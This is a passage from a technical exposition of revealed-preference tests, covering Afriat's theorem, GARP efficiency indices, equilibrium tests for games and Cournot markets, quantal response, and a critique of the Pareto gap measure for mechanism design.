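Suppose the agent picks (4,1) at prices (1,2) and (1,4) at prices (2,1). It spends 6 each time and could not have afforded the other bundle, so there is no cycle. The Afriat inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁
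u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂.

One solution is u₁ = u₂ = 6 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. If a and b are the quantities of the two goods, the first plane is 6 + (a + 2b − 6) = a + 2b and the second is 2a + b. The utility is therefore

U(a,b) = min{a + 2b, 2a + b}.

Both chosen bundles have a utility of 6. At prices (1,2), a bundle that costs at most 6 has a + 2b ≤ 6, so its utility can't exceed 6. The same reasoning works at prices (2,1).

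Many other utilities also fit the data. Setting u₂ to 8 makes the agent prefer (1,4) to (4,1), and setting it to 4 reverses the preference. More generally, *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that if the choices don't rank two bundles, utilities that fit the data can rank them either way.

The choices still help predict what the agent will do next. Suppose both prices become 1 and the budget is 5, enough for either earlier bundle. If the agent bought (5,0), we would conclude that it likes (5,0) at least as much as (4,1). But at prices (1,2) it spent 6 on (4,1) when (5,0) cost only 5, so buying (5,0) now would complete a cycle. The same argument applies at the other end of the budget line, so only bundles with between 1 and 4 units of each good are consistent with GARP. Krishnamurthy's general rule is to predict the set of all affordable choices that would keep the whole dataset consistent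 with GARP.

Now swap the two choices, so that the agent picks (1,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,1) at prices (2,1). It spends 9 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 6. With u₁ and u₂ again standing for the utilities of the first and second choices, the inequalities become

u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁
u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. No locally non-satiated utility explains these choices.

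An agent can fail this test without choosing badly, because the theorem assumes divisible quantities. Dziewulski and colleagues describe an agent that can buy only whole units. It buys one unit of the first good at prices (3,2) and one unit of the second at prices (2,3). This violates GARP, since it buys the more expensive good both times. But if it cares only about the total number of units, it has done as well as it can, because 3 isn't enough to buy two units. If it could spend the leftover money on something divisible that it values, it would buy the cheaper good and satisfy GARP. A transmitter with only a few power settings could fail the test for the same reason.

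### Measuring the size of a failure

Real purchase data often violate GARP, so economists measure how serious the violations are. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973. For a given fraction e, a choice of x over y counts only if y cost no more than e times what the agent spent. As e falls, fewer comparisons count, and the index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP. In the failing dataset, the alternative cost 6 when the agent spent 9. If e is above 2/3, both comparisons are strict and form a cycle. At exactly 2/3 neither is strict, so the index is 2/3.

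At this value of e, some increasing utility makes each chosen bundle at least as good as anything that costs up to two-thirds of what the agent spent. The utility we built for the passing dataset is one example. It gives each chosen bundle a utility of 6, although the agent could have spent its 9 on (3,3) and had a utility of 9. The agent could also have reached a utility of 6 by spending only 6. We can therefore describe it as maximising utility imperfectly or as minimising cost imperfectly. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) shows that, for well-behaved utilities, we cannot tell the two descriptions apart from choices alone.

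*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can also equal 1 even though GARP fails, if one of the comparisons involves an exact tie in cost. Suppose the agent buys (4,1) at prices (1,2), when (2,2) also costs 6. It then buys (2,2) for 8 at prices (1,3), when (4,1) costs 7. These choices form a cycle, but the first comparison no longer holds once e is even slightly below 1.

Snow and Krishnamurthy also use an additive relaxation, GARP_F. A comparison counts only if the alternative was cheaper by at least F, and a cycle is a violation only if the alternative in the comparison that closes it was cheaper by more than F. In the failing dataset, the agent could have saved 3 each time, so the violation persists for any F below 3 and disappears at F = 3. In the Afriat inequalities, F is added to every cost difference. With F = 3, both differences rise from −3 to 0, so u₁ = u₂ is a solution.

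The value of F depends on the units. With prices in cents instead of dollars, F would be 300, while the CCEI would still be 2/3. The two measures can also rank two agents' consistency differently. If another agent spent 900 on each of two choices and could have saved 6 each time by swapping them, its F would be 6, which is worse than 3, but its CCEI would be 0.993, which is better than 2/3. If we rescale the prices so that every budget is 1, F equals one minus the CCEI, or 1/3 in our example, and the two rankings match.

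Definitions of the CCEI also vary. Snow and Krishnamurthy allow a different e for each observation and take the highest possible average. We can break the cycle in the failing dataset by leaving e at 1 for one observation and reducing it to just under 2/3 for the other, so their version gives 5/6 for the same two choices.

### Nonlinear limits

A regulator's limits need not work like prices. Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, extend the theorem to limits of the form gₜ(x) ≤ 0, where gₜ is continuous and increasing and the agent uses its whole allowance, so that gₜ(xₜ) = 0. The value gₜ(xₛ) takes the place of the cost difference pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ). The inequalities become

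uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ gₜ(xₛ),

and the constructed utility is the minimum over t of uₜ + λₜ gₜ(x). If the agent faces several limits at once, we can take gₜ to be the largest of their functions.

This utility is a minimum of surfaces that may be curved, so it need not be concave. With linear prices, a finite dataset can never refute concavity, because if any non-satiated utility fits, so does a concave one. Curved limits can make concavity testable. Suppose a firm divides its power between two bands. It picks (3,4) under the limit a² + b² ≤ 25 and (7,0) under the limit 2a + b ≤ 14. The second limit also allows (3,4), which uses only 10 of the 14 units, so we can infer that the firm prefers (7,0). The first limit rules out (7,0), so the choices don't form a cycle. An increasing utility such as min{a² + b² − 25, 2a + b − 10} fits both.

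No concave utility explains the firm's choices. The bundle (3.5, 3.5) lies one-eighth of the way from (3,4) to (7,0), so a concave utility would give it at least seven-eighths of the utility of (3,4) plus one-eighth of the utility of (7,0). This sum is more than the utility of (3,4), because (7,0) has the higher utility of the two. But the firm chose (3,4) under the first limit, which also allowed (3.5, 3.5), since its squares add up to 24.5.

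Forges and Minelli give a general test for limits that, like this circle, bulge outwards and have a unique tangent at the agent's choice. They replace each limit with that tangent and check GARP as usual. The tangent to the circle at (3,4) is 3a + 4b = 25. At the bundle (7,0), 3a + 4b is 21, which is less than 25, so the bundle falls inside the new limit and completes a cycle.

For limits that curve the other way, so that the region beyond them is convex, finite data that satisfy GARP again cannot refute concavity. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) shows that GARP guarantees convex preferences in this case even with infinitely many observations. (Preferences are convex if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them.) Snow and Krishnamurthy require their constraint functions to be concave, so their limits are of this kind. Assuming concave utilities therefore does not make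 their test harder to pass, but the data can't support the assumption either.

Finite data can, however, rule out a differentiable utility. Dziewulski and colleagues show that if an agent picks the same bundle at two different price ratios, and the bundle contains some of every good, the agent's utility must have a kink at that bundle.

### Why the utility is only a ranking

We can rescale U or apply any other increasing transformation, such as U³, without changing the agent's choices. So a utility of 9 for (3,3) and 6 for (4,1) doesn't mean that (3,3) is one and a half times as good.

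If utility is quasilinear, U(x) is the value of bundle x, measured in money. Then U(xₛ) − pₜ·xₛ can't exceed U(xₜ) − pₜ·xₜ, which is the Afriat inequality with λₜ = 1. In the passing dataset, the utilities of (4,1) and (1,4) can differ by at most 3 units of money. Quasilinearity is a stronger assumption, and some datasets that satisfy GARP are inconsistent with it.

### Why budgets have to cross

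Passing the test means little if the agent could hardly have failed. Suppose prices stay at (1,2) while the budget rises from 6 to 8 and then to 12. Each budget set contains the smaller ones. If the agent spends everything, it can never afford a later choice at an earlier observation, so a cycle is impossible whatever it buys. A violation requires budget sets that cross, so that each contains some bundles that the other does not.

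With a single good, budgets never cross. Each budget sets a maximum quantity, and an agent with any increasing utility chooses that maximum. The power caps on the two radio firms revealed so little because each firm had only one quantity to choose.

Having several goods doesn't solve the problem by itself. Snow and Krishnamurthy generate their probes by shifting one base limit by different amounts in a fixed direction, and they assume the boundary of each shifted limit follows a level curve of the original. In their linear example, this produces parallel budget lines, so an agent that always used its full allowance would pass the test whatever it chose.

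Even when budgets cross, the test can be weak. In 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random along their budget lines. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the usual benchmark for a test's power to this idea. Suppose an agent has 6 to spend at prices (1,2) and again at (2,1). The budget lines cross at (2,2), and one-third of each lies inside the other budget. The agent fails the test only if it chooses from that third both times. An agent choosing uniformly at random would do this with probability 1/9, so it would pass eight times out of nine.

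For data that pass, the Afriat Power Index measures how much the budgets would have to change before a violation appeared. In our passing dataset, the agent had 6 to spend and the alternative cost 9, so the budgets would have to grow by 50%, which is large enough to indicate a weak test.

Bringing the prices closer together makes violations smaller and easier to confuse with recording errors. At prices (10,11) and (11,10), with equal budgets, a random agent would fail about 23% of the time, but no violation could waste more than about 9% of the budget. Adding observations is more useful, because each new budget that crosses the earlier ones gives the agent another chance to contradict itself. For a firm with two bands, the regulator should therefore vary how heavily the limit weighs on each band, as well as the total allowance.

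## Testing whether interacting agents are in equilibrium

Afriat's test assumes that an agent's utility depends only on its own choice, which is rarely true in a game. Suppose a radio firm puts 1 unit of power in band 1 and 4 units in band 2 at prices (1,2), then 4 and 1 at prices (2,1). These choices violate GARP, so the test would reject the firm as a utility maximizer. But if a rival was using band 1 the first time and band 2 the second, the firm may just have been avoiding the rival's band. If a and b are the firm's power in the two bands, each choice is optimal for a utility of min{4a, b} in the first case and min{a, 4b} in the second.

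The obvious remedy is to let each agent's utility depend on its rivals' actions, but this makes the model hard to contradict. To Nash-rationalise the data is to find a utility for each agent under which its observed choice was best, given the others' choices. If the rivals never repeat their actions exactly, the observer can give the agent a separate utility for each observation, so no data can contradict the model. Requiring utility to vary smoothly with the rivals' actions doesn't help, because the observer can blend one utility gradually into the next. Contradictions can arise only among observations where the rivals' actions were identical, which hardly ever happens if actions are continuous quantities such as power. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014), by Krishnamurthy and William Hoiles, accepts that most datasets would pass this test.

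A useful test therefore needs either a limit on how rivals can affect an agent's utility or a way to make their actions repeat.

### Games with a potential

In a potential game, a single function V of everyone's actions tracks each agent's incentive to deviate. In the ordinal version, an agent who changes its action raises its own utility if and only if the change raises V. In the exact version, the agent's utility and V change by the same amount. The radio game without a charge has an exact potential, the number of firms using high power. Either firm gains 1 by switching to high power, and the switch also raises V by 1.

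V leaves out the harm a firm does to its rival, so it does not measure welfare. In the radio game, V is highest where the firms' total payoff is lowest.

For smooth utilities, an exact potential exists only if the agents affect each other's incentives symmetrically. If an extra unit of firm 1's transmit power reduces what firm 2 gains from its own next unit, an extra unit of firm 2's power must reduce firm 1's gain by the same amount. This symmetry could easily fail when a strong transmitter sits next to a weaker firm's receiver.

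If V is smooth and concave in all the actions taken together, and each agent has its own budget, play is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it maximises V. The group then behaves like one agent with several budgets, and a version of Afriat's theorem applies. Krishnamurthy credits it to the economist Rahul Deb. Let xₜⁱ be agent i's choice at observation t. A strictly increasing, concave ordinal potential rationalises the data exactly when there are numbers vₜ and λₜⁱ > 0 such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

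vₛ ≤ vₜ + Σᵢ λₜⁱ pₜ·(xₛⁱ − xₜⁱ).

Each observation has one v for the whole group and a separate λ for each agent. With N observations and P agents, the test is a linear program with about N² constraints and (P + 1)N unknowns. A solution also gives a potential, V(x) = minₜ {vₜ + Σᵢ λₜⁱ pₜ·(xⁱ − xₜⁱ)}, which an observer can maximise under new prices to predict play.

The separate λs make the test easy to pass. Suppose firm 1 makes the inconsistent choices above, so that its other bundle would have cost 3 less each time. Firm 2 makes the opposite choices, and its other bundle would have cost 3 more each time. The inequalities are

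v₂ ≤ v₁ − 3λ₁¹ + 3λ₁²
v₁ ≤ v₂ − 3λ₂¹ + 3λ₂².

Setting every λ to 1 and v₁ = v₂ solves them, so the pair passes although firm 1 fails on its own. In general, if one agent satisfies GARP without exact ties in cost, the group passes whatever the others do, because we can make the other agents' λs small enough not to matter.

Adding observations strengthens the test, but with only two, the group fails only if every agent could have afforded, in each observation, the bundle it chose in the other, and at least one could have saved money by switching. An agent choosing at random from the two budget lines in the previous section would fail the one-agent test with probability 1/9. Two such agents choosing independently would fail the group test with probability 1/81, and three with probability 1/729, so adding agents weakens the test.

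Passing the test also doesn't show whether the play is efficient. We can always explain the data by giving every agent the reconstructed V as its own utility, in which case the observed play maximises the sum of their utilities.

### Power consumption, tweets and bids

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles applied the potential-game test to electricity use in the ten zones of Ontario's power grid, over 79 days from January 2013. The prices were the average electricity prices from midnight to noon and from noon to midnight, and each zone's response was its consumption in the same two periods. Every zone failed Afriat's test on its own, but the ten together passed the potential-game test. In the reconstructed potential, power had a higher marginal value in the first half of the day. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles concluded that the zones' behaviour was consistent with play in a concave potential game.

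Every zone failed individually, so the group did not pass merely because one zone was consistent. Still, the group test fails only if the zones' contradictions line up on the same days, and *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* gives no estimate of how often unrelated consumption would pass. The weather could also explain the individual failures more simply. It changes the demand for heating, so a zone's utility probably changed from day to day, which would violate GARP even if the zones were not playing a game. The wholesale price also depends on demand, so it is not a probe set independently of the agents' behaviour.

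(The chapter lists as an equivalent condition for passing that each agent satisfy GARP separately. The Ontario result contradicts this, as does the example of the two firms. Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph leaves the condition out.)

The social-network data are less informative. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles counted tweets over 80 days from 1 January 2013 and treated Twitter users as a single agent, so they tested for utility maximisation, not equilibrium. The "prices" were the number of tweets mentioning Sony and the reciprocal of the number mentioning Playstation. The "goods" were the numbers mentioning Microsoft and Xbox. The data passed the test, and also passed with the Xbox count inverted and with both counts inverted. The same tweets were therefore consistent with a utility that rises with mentions of Xbox and with one that falls.

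The units may explain this. The cost of a bundle is Sony tweets times Microsoft tweets, plus Xbox tweets divided by Playstation tweets. If the daily counts run into the thousands, the first term is in the millions, while the second is probably near 1. The data then amount to choices of a single good, which can't produce a violation. Inverting the counts doesn't change this, because the second term remains tiny compared with the first.

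They also tested, again one at a time, 12 Princeton students who bid for exam questions in six auctions in 2011. One student failed when the analysis used the average bid as part of the response, and a different student failed when it used the average change in bid instead.

### Restricting the available actions

If each agent has only a few possible actions, rivals' actions repeat. The observer can then remove some actions and watch what the agents choose from the rest. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, calls joint choices Nash-rationalisable if there are fixed preferences under which the agents' choices in every restricted game are exactly that game's Nash equilibria.

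His characterisation combines a condition on shrinking games with one on enlarging them. If a pair of actions is an equilibrium, it must remain one when the observer removes other actions, because the agents then have fewer ways to deviate. If a pair is an equilibrium in two games, it must also be one in the game that combines their available actions. Any action an agent could switch to in the larger game was already available in one of the smaller games, where the agent had no reason to switch to it against the same rival action.

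The data requirements are heavy. Sprumont assumes that the observer sees play for every combination of non-empty subsets of the agents' actions, including games where only one agent has any choice. With two agents and five actions each, that means 31 × 31 = 961 games, and with ten actions each, more than a million.

Even this much data may not reveal whether play is efficient. For two agents who always select a single outcome, Sprumont proves that any Nash-rationalisable behaviour is also Pareto-rationalisable. This means that some other preferences make every selected outcome the only one that can't be improved for one agent without harming the other. For example, if the regulator tried every possible ban on power levels, the invented utilities for the radio firms would still fit their behaviour and make it efficient.

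With data from only some of the games, it matters what we ask of an explanation. If the observed play only has to be an equilibrium, the test is simple. For each action by the rival, the agent's choices show which of its own actions it prefers, and the observer looks for a cycle. For example, suppose Row plays Top when Column plays Left. The observer then removes Right, and Row switches to Bottom although Column still plays Left. No payoffs can make both choices strictly best. (Without the word "strictly", zero payoffs would again explain everything.)

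A more demanding explanation would make the observed outcomes the only equilibria. At every other outcome, some agent must then want to deviate, but the data don't show which agent or to which action. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2018) reports that Galambos proved it is NP-hard to decide whether such an explanation exists.

Barman and colleagues ask instead whether one can tell from the data how complicated a two-player game is. They measure complexity by the rank of the sum of the two players' payoff matrices. The rank is zero if the game is zero-sum, and one if the total payoff at each outcome is a number for Row's action times a number for Column's.

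Data can sometimes rule out a zero-sum game. Suppose the observer sees both (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) played as strict equilibria of the same two-by-two game. Row must earn more at each equilibrium than at the other outcome in the same column, and Column must earn more than at the other outcome in the same row. Adding these four comparisons shows that the players' total payoffs at the two equilibria exceed their total payoffs at the other two outcomes. The game therefore can't be zero-sum, because both totals would then be zero.

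But how much the observer can learn depends on how the games overlap. Barman and colleagues prove that if every two games are either nested or share no outcomes, and each has a single equilibrium, then a zero-sum game fits any rationalisable data. An experimenter who only keeps adding actions therefore can't show that the players have any interests in common. This resembles the earlier problem with budgets that never cross. It is also a problem for a designer, because a zero-sum game leaves nothing to improve. The observer can learn more from games that overlap without one containing the other, and for some datasets with n actions per player, only a game of rank at least roughly √n fits.

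For mixed strategies, Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2013), in *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior*, turn the test into a linear program. The program searches for payoffs between 0 and 1 that give all the actions an agent plays in an observation the same expected payoff, and every unplayed action an expected payoff at least δ lower. The data are rationalisable exactly when the largest possible δ is positive. Suppose Row mixes Top and Bottom when Column plays Left a quarter of the time, and again when Column plays Left three-quarters of the time. Row must be indifferent both times, so Top and Bottom must have equal payoffs against Left and equal payoffs against Right. If Row then plays only Top when Column plays Left half the time, the data fail the test because Bottom's expected payoff is no lower than Top's.

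If both players play every action in every observation, zero payoffs fit the data again, because there are no unplayed actions that must pay less by the margin δ.

### A known market form

In the Cournot model, firms selling an identical good each choose how much to produce, and the price depends on total output, so a rival's output affects a firm only through the price. Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013), in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, use this structure to test for equilibrium when the observer sees only the price and each firm's output. They assume that each firm's cost function stays the same across observations, while demand can shift in any way as long as the demand curve slopes down.

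These assumptions alone are too weak to test the model. If costs can follow any increasing function, the model fits any data in which no firm produces the same quantity twice. Such data can contradict the model if we also assume that each firm's marginal cost never falls as its output rises.

Suppose the price is P and firm i produces Qᵢ. Selling one more unit brings in the price but also lowers the price on all the firm's other units. If the demand curve has slope −k, the firm stops where its marginal cost is cᵢ = P − kQᵢ. Rearranging gives

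(P − cᵢ)/Qᵢ = k.

The observer doesn't know k, but it must be the same for every firm in the market at that time. The test is whether there are marginal costs that satisfy this condition at each observation and never fall as a firm's output rises. This is again a linear program.

In one of their examples, two firms produce 60 and 110 units at a price of 4, and later produce 50 and 100 at a price of 10. In the second observation, the larger firm's marginal cost can't be negative, so k is at most 10/100 = 0.1. The smaller firm's marginal cost is therefore at least 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 at 50 units, and it must also be at least 5 at 60 units. But the firm sold 60 units at a price of 4, and no firm in a Cournot equilibrium produces at a marginal cost above the price. The firms cut output together and raised the price, which might be relevant to a competition authority.

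Sometimes outputs alone are enough to reject equilibrium. If demand slopes strictly down, the larger of two firms must have the lower marginal cost in equilibrium. Suppose firm 1 produces 20 and firm 2 produces 15, so firm 1 has the lower marginal cost. Later firm 1 produces 15 and firm 2 produces 16. Firm 1's marginal cost can't have risen and firm 2's can't have fallen, so firm 1 must still have the lower marginal cost. This contradicts equilibrium, because firm 1 is now the smaller firm.

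The test also works when the observer has data for only some of the firms, because any subset of firms in a Cournot equilibrium must satisfy the same conditions. If the data pass the test, they also give upper and lower limits on the firms' marginal costs.

Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to oil-producing countries inside and outside OPEC, the producers' cartel, and clearly rejected the Cournot model. But a later version of the test, which allows for errors in the output data, doesn't reject Cournot play in the oil market at the 5% level. A rejection also wouldn't prove collusion, since the firms' costs might have changed or the firms might have been competing in some other way.

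### Agents who make mistakes

The tests so far assume that agents always choose the best action. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent instead adds a random shock to the expected payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. These expected payoffs depend on how often the other agents choose each of their actions. The logit version, which Liao and colleagues used to recover payoffs, fixes the distribution of the shocks. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that, without strong assumptions about the shocks, the model can fit any play in a given game.

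It is easy to see how. Suppose Top pays 1 more than Bottom, but the agent plays Bottom nine times in ten. Let the shock to Bottom minus the shock to Top be 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. Its average is zero, and it outweighs Top's advantage exactly nine times in ten. (The model requires a continuous distribution, but spreading these two values out slightly makes no difference.)

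In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018) derive a test by assuming that the distribution of shocks is the same across a series of games with different payoffs. With only two actions, this means an agent can't play an action less often when that action's payoff advantage over the other grows. With more actions, the test needs a condition on all the payoffs and probabilities together.

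Let u be the list of an agent's expected payoffs, one for each action, and let φ(u) be the average value of the best action after adding the shocks. The function φ is convex, and its slope with respect to each payoff is the probability of choosing that action. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so for any two games m and m + 1,

φ(uᵐ⁺¹) ≥ φ(uᵐ) + πᵐ·(uᵐ⁺¹ − uᵐ),

where πᵐ lists the choice probabilities in game m. If we add these inequalities around a cycle of games that returns to its starting point, the φ terms cancel and leave

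Σₘ πᵐ·(uᵐ⁺¹ − uᵐ) ≤ 0.

This condition, called cyclic monotonicity, doesn't involve φ, so the observer can test it without choosing a distribution for the shocks. For a cycle of two games, it requires probabilities to move, on balance, towards the actions whose payoffs rose most.

Melo and colleagues recruited 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, to play card games that extend matching pennies to three cards (1, 2 and Joker). The four games differed only in Row's payoffs, and each session used two or all four. The students played 10 or 20 rounds of each game, took both roles and had a new random opponent each round. In Nash equilibrium, Row plays each card a third of the time in every game, and only Column's probabilities change between games.

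Row players did not behave that way. In the second game, raising Row's payoff for a match on Joker from 30 to 55 led them to play Joker 44% of the time. Quantal response allows for this shift, but other changes were harder to explain. Given Column players' actual choices, card 2 paid Row about 0.3 less than card 1 in the third game and about 1.9 more in the fourth. Yet Row players chose card 2 46% of the time in the third game and only 22% in the fourth.

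With all the data pooled, the test statistic was 68.2, against a critical value of 30.0 at the 5% level, so Melo and colleagues rejected quantal response equilibrium. All the violations came from Row players. Differences between people may be part of the reason, because a group's average behaviour can violate the condition even if every member satisfies it with their own distribution of shocks. When Melo and colleagues tested the 96 students separately, they rejected the model for 29 at the 5% level and for 41 at the 20% level.

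The individual results support the model only weakly. On average, a student's choices violated about 42% of the inequalities, and chance could explain many of these violations because students played so few rounds of each game. Melo and colleagues' simulations of the test used at least 250 rounds per game. The individual tests also examine only whether a student responds sensibly to opponents' play, not whether the opponents do the same. The conclusions changed little when Melo and colleagues allowed for risk aversion, but they depend on the shocks having the same distribution in every game and on the players not switching between equilibria.

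The experimenters could calculate expected payoffs because they had set the payoffs themselves. A regulator that doesn't know the firms' payoffs could use the condition only in special cases. If it changes the charges on a firm's actions and the rivals' mixes stay the same, the firm's expected payoffs change only by the change in the charges. The products of each action's change in charge and its change in probability should then add up to zero or less. But rivals usually respond too. In the earlier tax example, where both players were in exact Nash equilibrium, the tax on Row changed only Column's mix.

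## Measuring how far observed play is from the social optimum

A designer can know that agents are in equilibrium without knowing how far their play is from the social optimum. Snow and Krishnamurthy measure this distance with the Pareto gap, which they derive from a test that economists developed for households.

### Testing whether a household is efficient

Members of a household share a budget but have different tastes. Cherchye, de Rock and Vermeulen (2011), in *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior*, test whether a household's purchases are Pareto efficient, meaning that nothing else it could afford would help one member without harming another. The observer sees prices and the household's total purchases, but usually not who consumed what.

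An efficient household can make choices that no individual with consistent preferences would make. In the dataset that failed GARP, a buyer spent 9 on (1,4) at prices (1,2) and 9 on (4,1) at prices (2,1), although the other bundle would have cost only 6 each time. Suppose the buyer is a couple in which one partner cares only about the first good and the other only about the second. The couple favored a different partner each time, but both purchases are efficient because a couple that has spent its whole budget can't have more of one good without giving up some of the other.

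In a 2008 working paper with the same title, they call purchases collectively rational if, at each observation, they maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The weights represent bargaining power and can change from one observation to the next. The couple's weights have to change, because a sum with fixed weights would be a single utility for the household, and no such utility fits choices that violate GARP.

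Some goods, such as heating, benefit everyone in the household. The test splits the price of each shared good into personalised prices, one for each member, that add up to the market price. A personalised price represents what another unit is worth to that member. If a unit of heating costs 3 and is worth 2 to one partner, it must be worth 1 to the other, because otherwise the couple would want to buy more or less of it. The data pass if there is some way to divide the prices and quantities so that each member m separately satisfies the Afriat inequalities,

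uₛᵐ ≤ uₜᵐ + λₜᵐ pₜᵐ·(qₛ − qₜ).

Here pₜᵐ lists member m's personalised prices and qₜ records who consumed what. Both may be unknown, and multiplying unknowns makes the test hard to compute. If the observer knows which goods are shared and which are private, then either the prices or the quantities are known for each good, and the test can be computed with integer programming.

A division that passes also shows how the members might have shared their budget. In one of the working paper's examples, a couple spends 26 at each of two observations. One division that passes gives the partners 13 each at the first observation, and 10 and 16 at the second.

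Cherchye and colleagues assume that no household member is worse off when another consumes more. If the observer can assign every purchase to a particular member, they also assume that no member's consumption affects anyone else. Each member then faces market prices for their own goods, and the test reduces to Afriat's test for each member separately.

In *An Afriat Theorem for the Collective Model of Household Consumption*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2008) allow for harm and also drop the assumption that utilities are concave. They find that no finite set of household purchases can show whether the members' consumption helps or harms one another. Any purchases that are efficient under some utilities with externalities are also efficient under some utilities without them.

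### From households to games

Snow and Krishnamurthy adapt the household test to games. Each agent has its own, possibly nonlinear, limits instead of a share in a common budget, and can use mixed strategies. The designer sees what each agent does, so the designer doesn't have to divide any quantities among them.

Let gₜⁱ(x) ≤ 0 be agent i's limit in probe t, and let gₜⁱ(μₛ) be the average value of gₜⁱ over the actions that agent i played in probe s. With a simple cap on power, this average is negative if the actions from probe s used less power than probe t allowed, and positive if they used more.

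Their Theorem 1 covers limits of a particular form, described below. It states that some concave, continuous and locally non-satiated utilities make the observed strategies socially optimal in every probe exactly when there are numbers uₜⁱ and λₜⁱ > 0 such that, for every agent i and every pair of probes s and t,

uₛⁱ ≤ uₜⁱ + λₜⁱ gₜⁱ(μₛ).

If these inequalities have no solution, the designer can relax them by adding the same amount r to every average. The Pareto gap is the smallest r ≥ 0 for which the relaxed inequalities have a solution:

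uₛⁱ ≤ uₜⁱ + λₜⁱ (gₜⁱ(μₛ) + r).

For a given r, this is a linear program. With four firms and ten probes, it has 80 unknowns and 400 inequalities, and a laptop can solve it almost instantly. Since r multiplies the unknown λs, finding the smallest r requires solving several such programs, for example to repeatedly halve the range in which r could lie.

This calculation is useful to a regulator because it needs no reports and no payoff formula. It also works for any observed strategies, whether or not they form an equilibrium, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the firms have finished adjusting to one another. The result is a number that the regulator can compare across mechanisms, rather than just a pass or fail.

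### What the number measures

For the single buyer who failed GARP, the gap is 3, which is also the smallest F for which the additive relaxation GARP_F holds. Snow and Krishnamurthy state in their Theorem 3 that the gap equals F exactly when GARP_F holds. Data that satisfy GARP_F for one value of F also satisfy it for every larger value, so the theorem only makes sense if F is the smallest value for which GARP_F holds.

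Even then, the two can differ if an agent leaves part of its allowance unused. Suppose the designer has a single observation, in which a firm uses 0.8 of the 1 unit of power it is allowed. GARP_F compares alternatives with what the firm actually used, and one observation can't form a cycle, so it holds at F = 0. But the inequalities for the gap include the case s = t, where the two u terms cancel and leave 0 ≤ −0.2 + r, so the gap is 0.2.

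Like F, the gap is in the units of the limits and doesn't measure lost utility. Elsewhere, Snow and Krishnamurthy define the loss they want to minimise as the difference between the highest possible total utility and the total that the agents achieve. The designer can't calculate this loss because the utilities are hidden, and so uses the gap instead.

None of the inequalities contains the u or λ of more than one agent. The agents share only r, so the gap for the group is just the largest of the gaps that we would get by testing each agent alone. The utilities that the proof constructs from a solution have the same separation:

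Uⁱ(x) = minₜ {uₜⁱ + λₜⁱ gₜⁱ(x)},

where x is agent i's own action. If these were the true utilities, nobody would affect anyone else, and selfish behaviour would automatically be efficient.

### A gap of zero at the worst outcome

Suppose two agents each choose a number between 0 and b, and agent i's true utility is xᵢ − 2xⱼ, where xⱼ is the other agent's choice. Each unit an agent adds raises its own utility by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. Both therefore choose b, whatever the other does, and each gets a utility of −b. If both had chosen 0, each would have had a utility of 0. The total utility is −(x₁ + x₂), so the equilibrium has the lowest total utility of any outcome.

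The designer probes the agents with b = 1, 2 and 3. The limit functions are gₜ(x) = x − bₜ, and the agents choose xₛ = bₛ, so gₜ(xₛ) = bₛ − bₜ. Setting uₜ = bₜ and every λ to 1 gives

bₛ ≤ bₜ + (bₛ − bₜ),

which holds with equality for every pair of probes. The gap is zero, although the agents lose a total of 2, 4 and 6 units of utility in the three probes. The constructed utility is Uⁱ(x) = x. Like the invented payoffs for the radio firms, it contains each agent's private gain and leaves out the harm.

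The example meets the paper's assumptions. The utilities are smooth, concave and increasing in each agent's own action, and the limits are shifted copies of one another. The example also doesn't depend on how we compare one agent's utility with another's, since both agents would prefer (0,0).

The designer now charges each agent a fee per unit. The table shows the effect, with total utility measured after the fee in the probe where b = 3.

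| Fee per unit | Each agent chooses | Total utility | Pareto gap over the three probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −9 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With a fee of 1.5, both agents choose 0 and reach the social optimum. But they leave their whole allowance unused, and the case s = t then requires r to be at least 3. A designer who wanted the smallest gap would reject the only fee in the table that works. (Like high charges in the paper's spectrum simulation, a fee above 1 breaks its assumption that utility rises with an agent's own action.)

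Efficient play fails the inequalities here because of a step in the proof of Theorem 1. To derive the inequalities from social optimality, Snow and Krishnamurthy argue that agents at the social optimum must use their whole allowances, since utilities are increasing. This holds if total utility rises with every agent's action, but the theorem requires only local non-satiation, and they later assume that each agent's utility rises with its own action. In the example, each agent's utility does rise with its own action, but total utility falls. The true utilities satisfy every condition listed in the theorem and make (0,0) socially optimal, yet the inequalities for (0,0) have no solution.

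### Why exact equilibrium play always passes

Under the paper's assumptions about utilities and limits, exact Nash play has a gap of zero for every mechanism, so the zero gap at the bad equilibrium is not specific to caps on a single quantity. Snow and Krishnamurthy don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from those assumptions and steps in their proof.

If an agent's utility strictly increases in its own action, all of its equilibrium actions lie on the boundary of its limit, where gₜⁱ(x) = 0. Otherwise, whenever it left part of its allowance unused, it could raise its action slightly without exceeding the limit and gain, whatever the others did. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the same fact.

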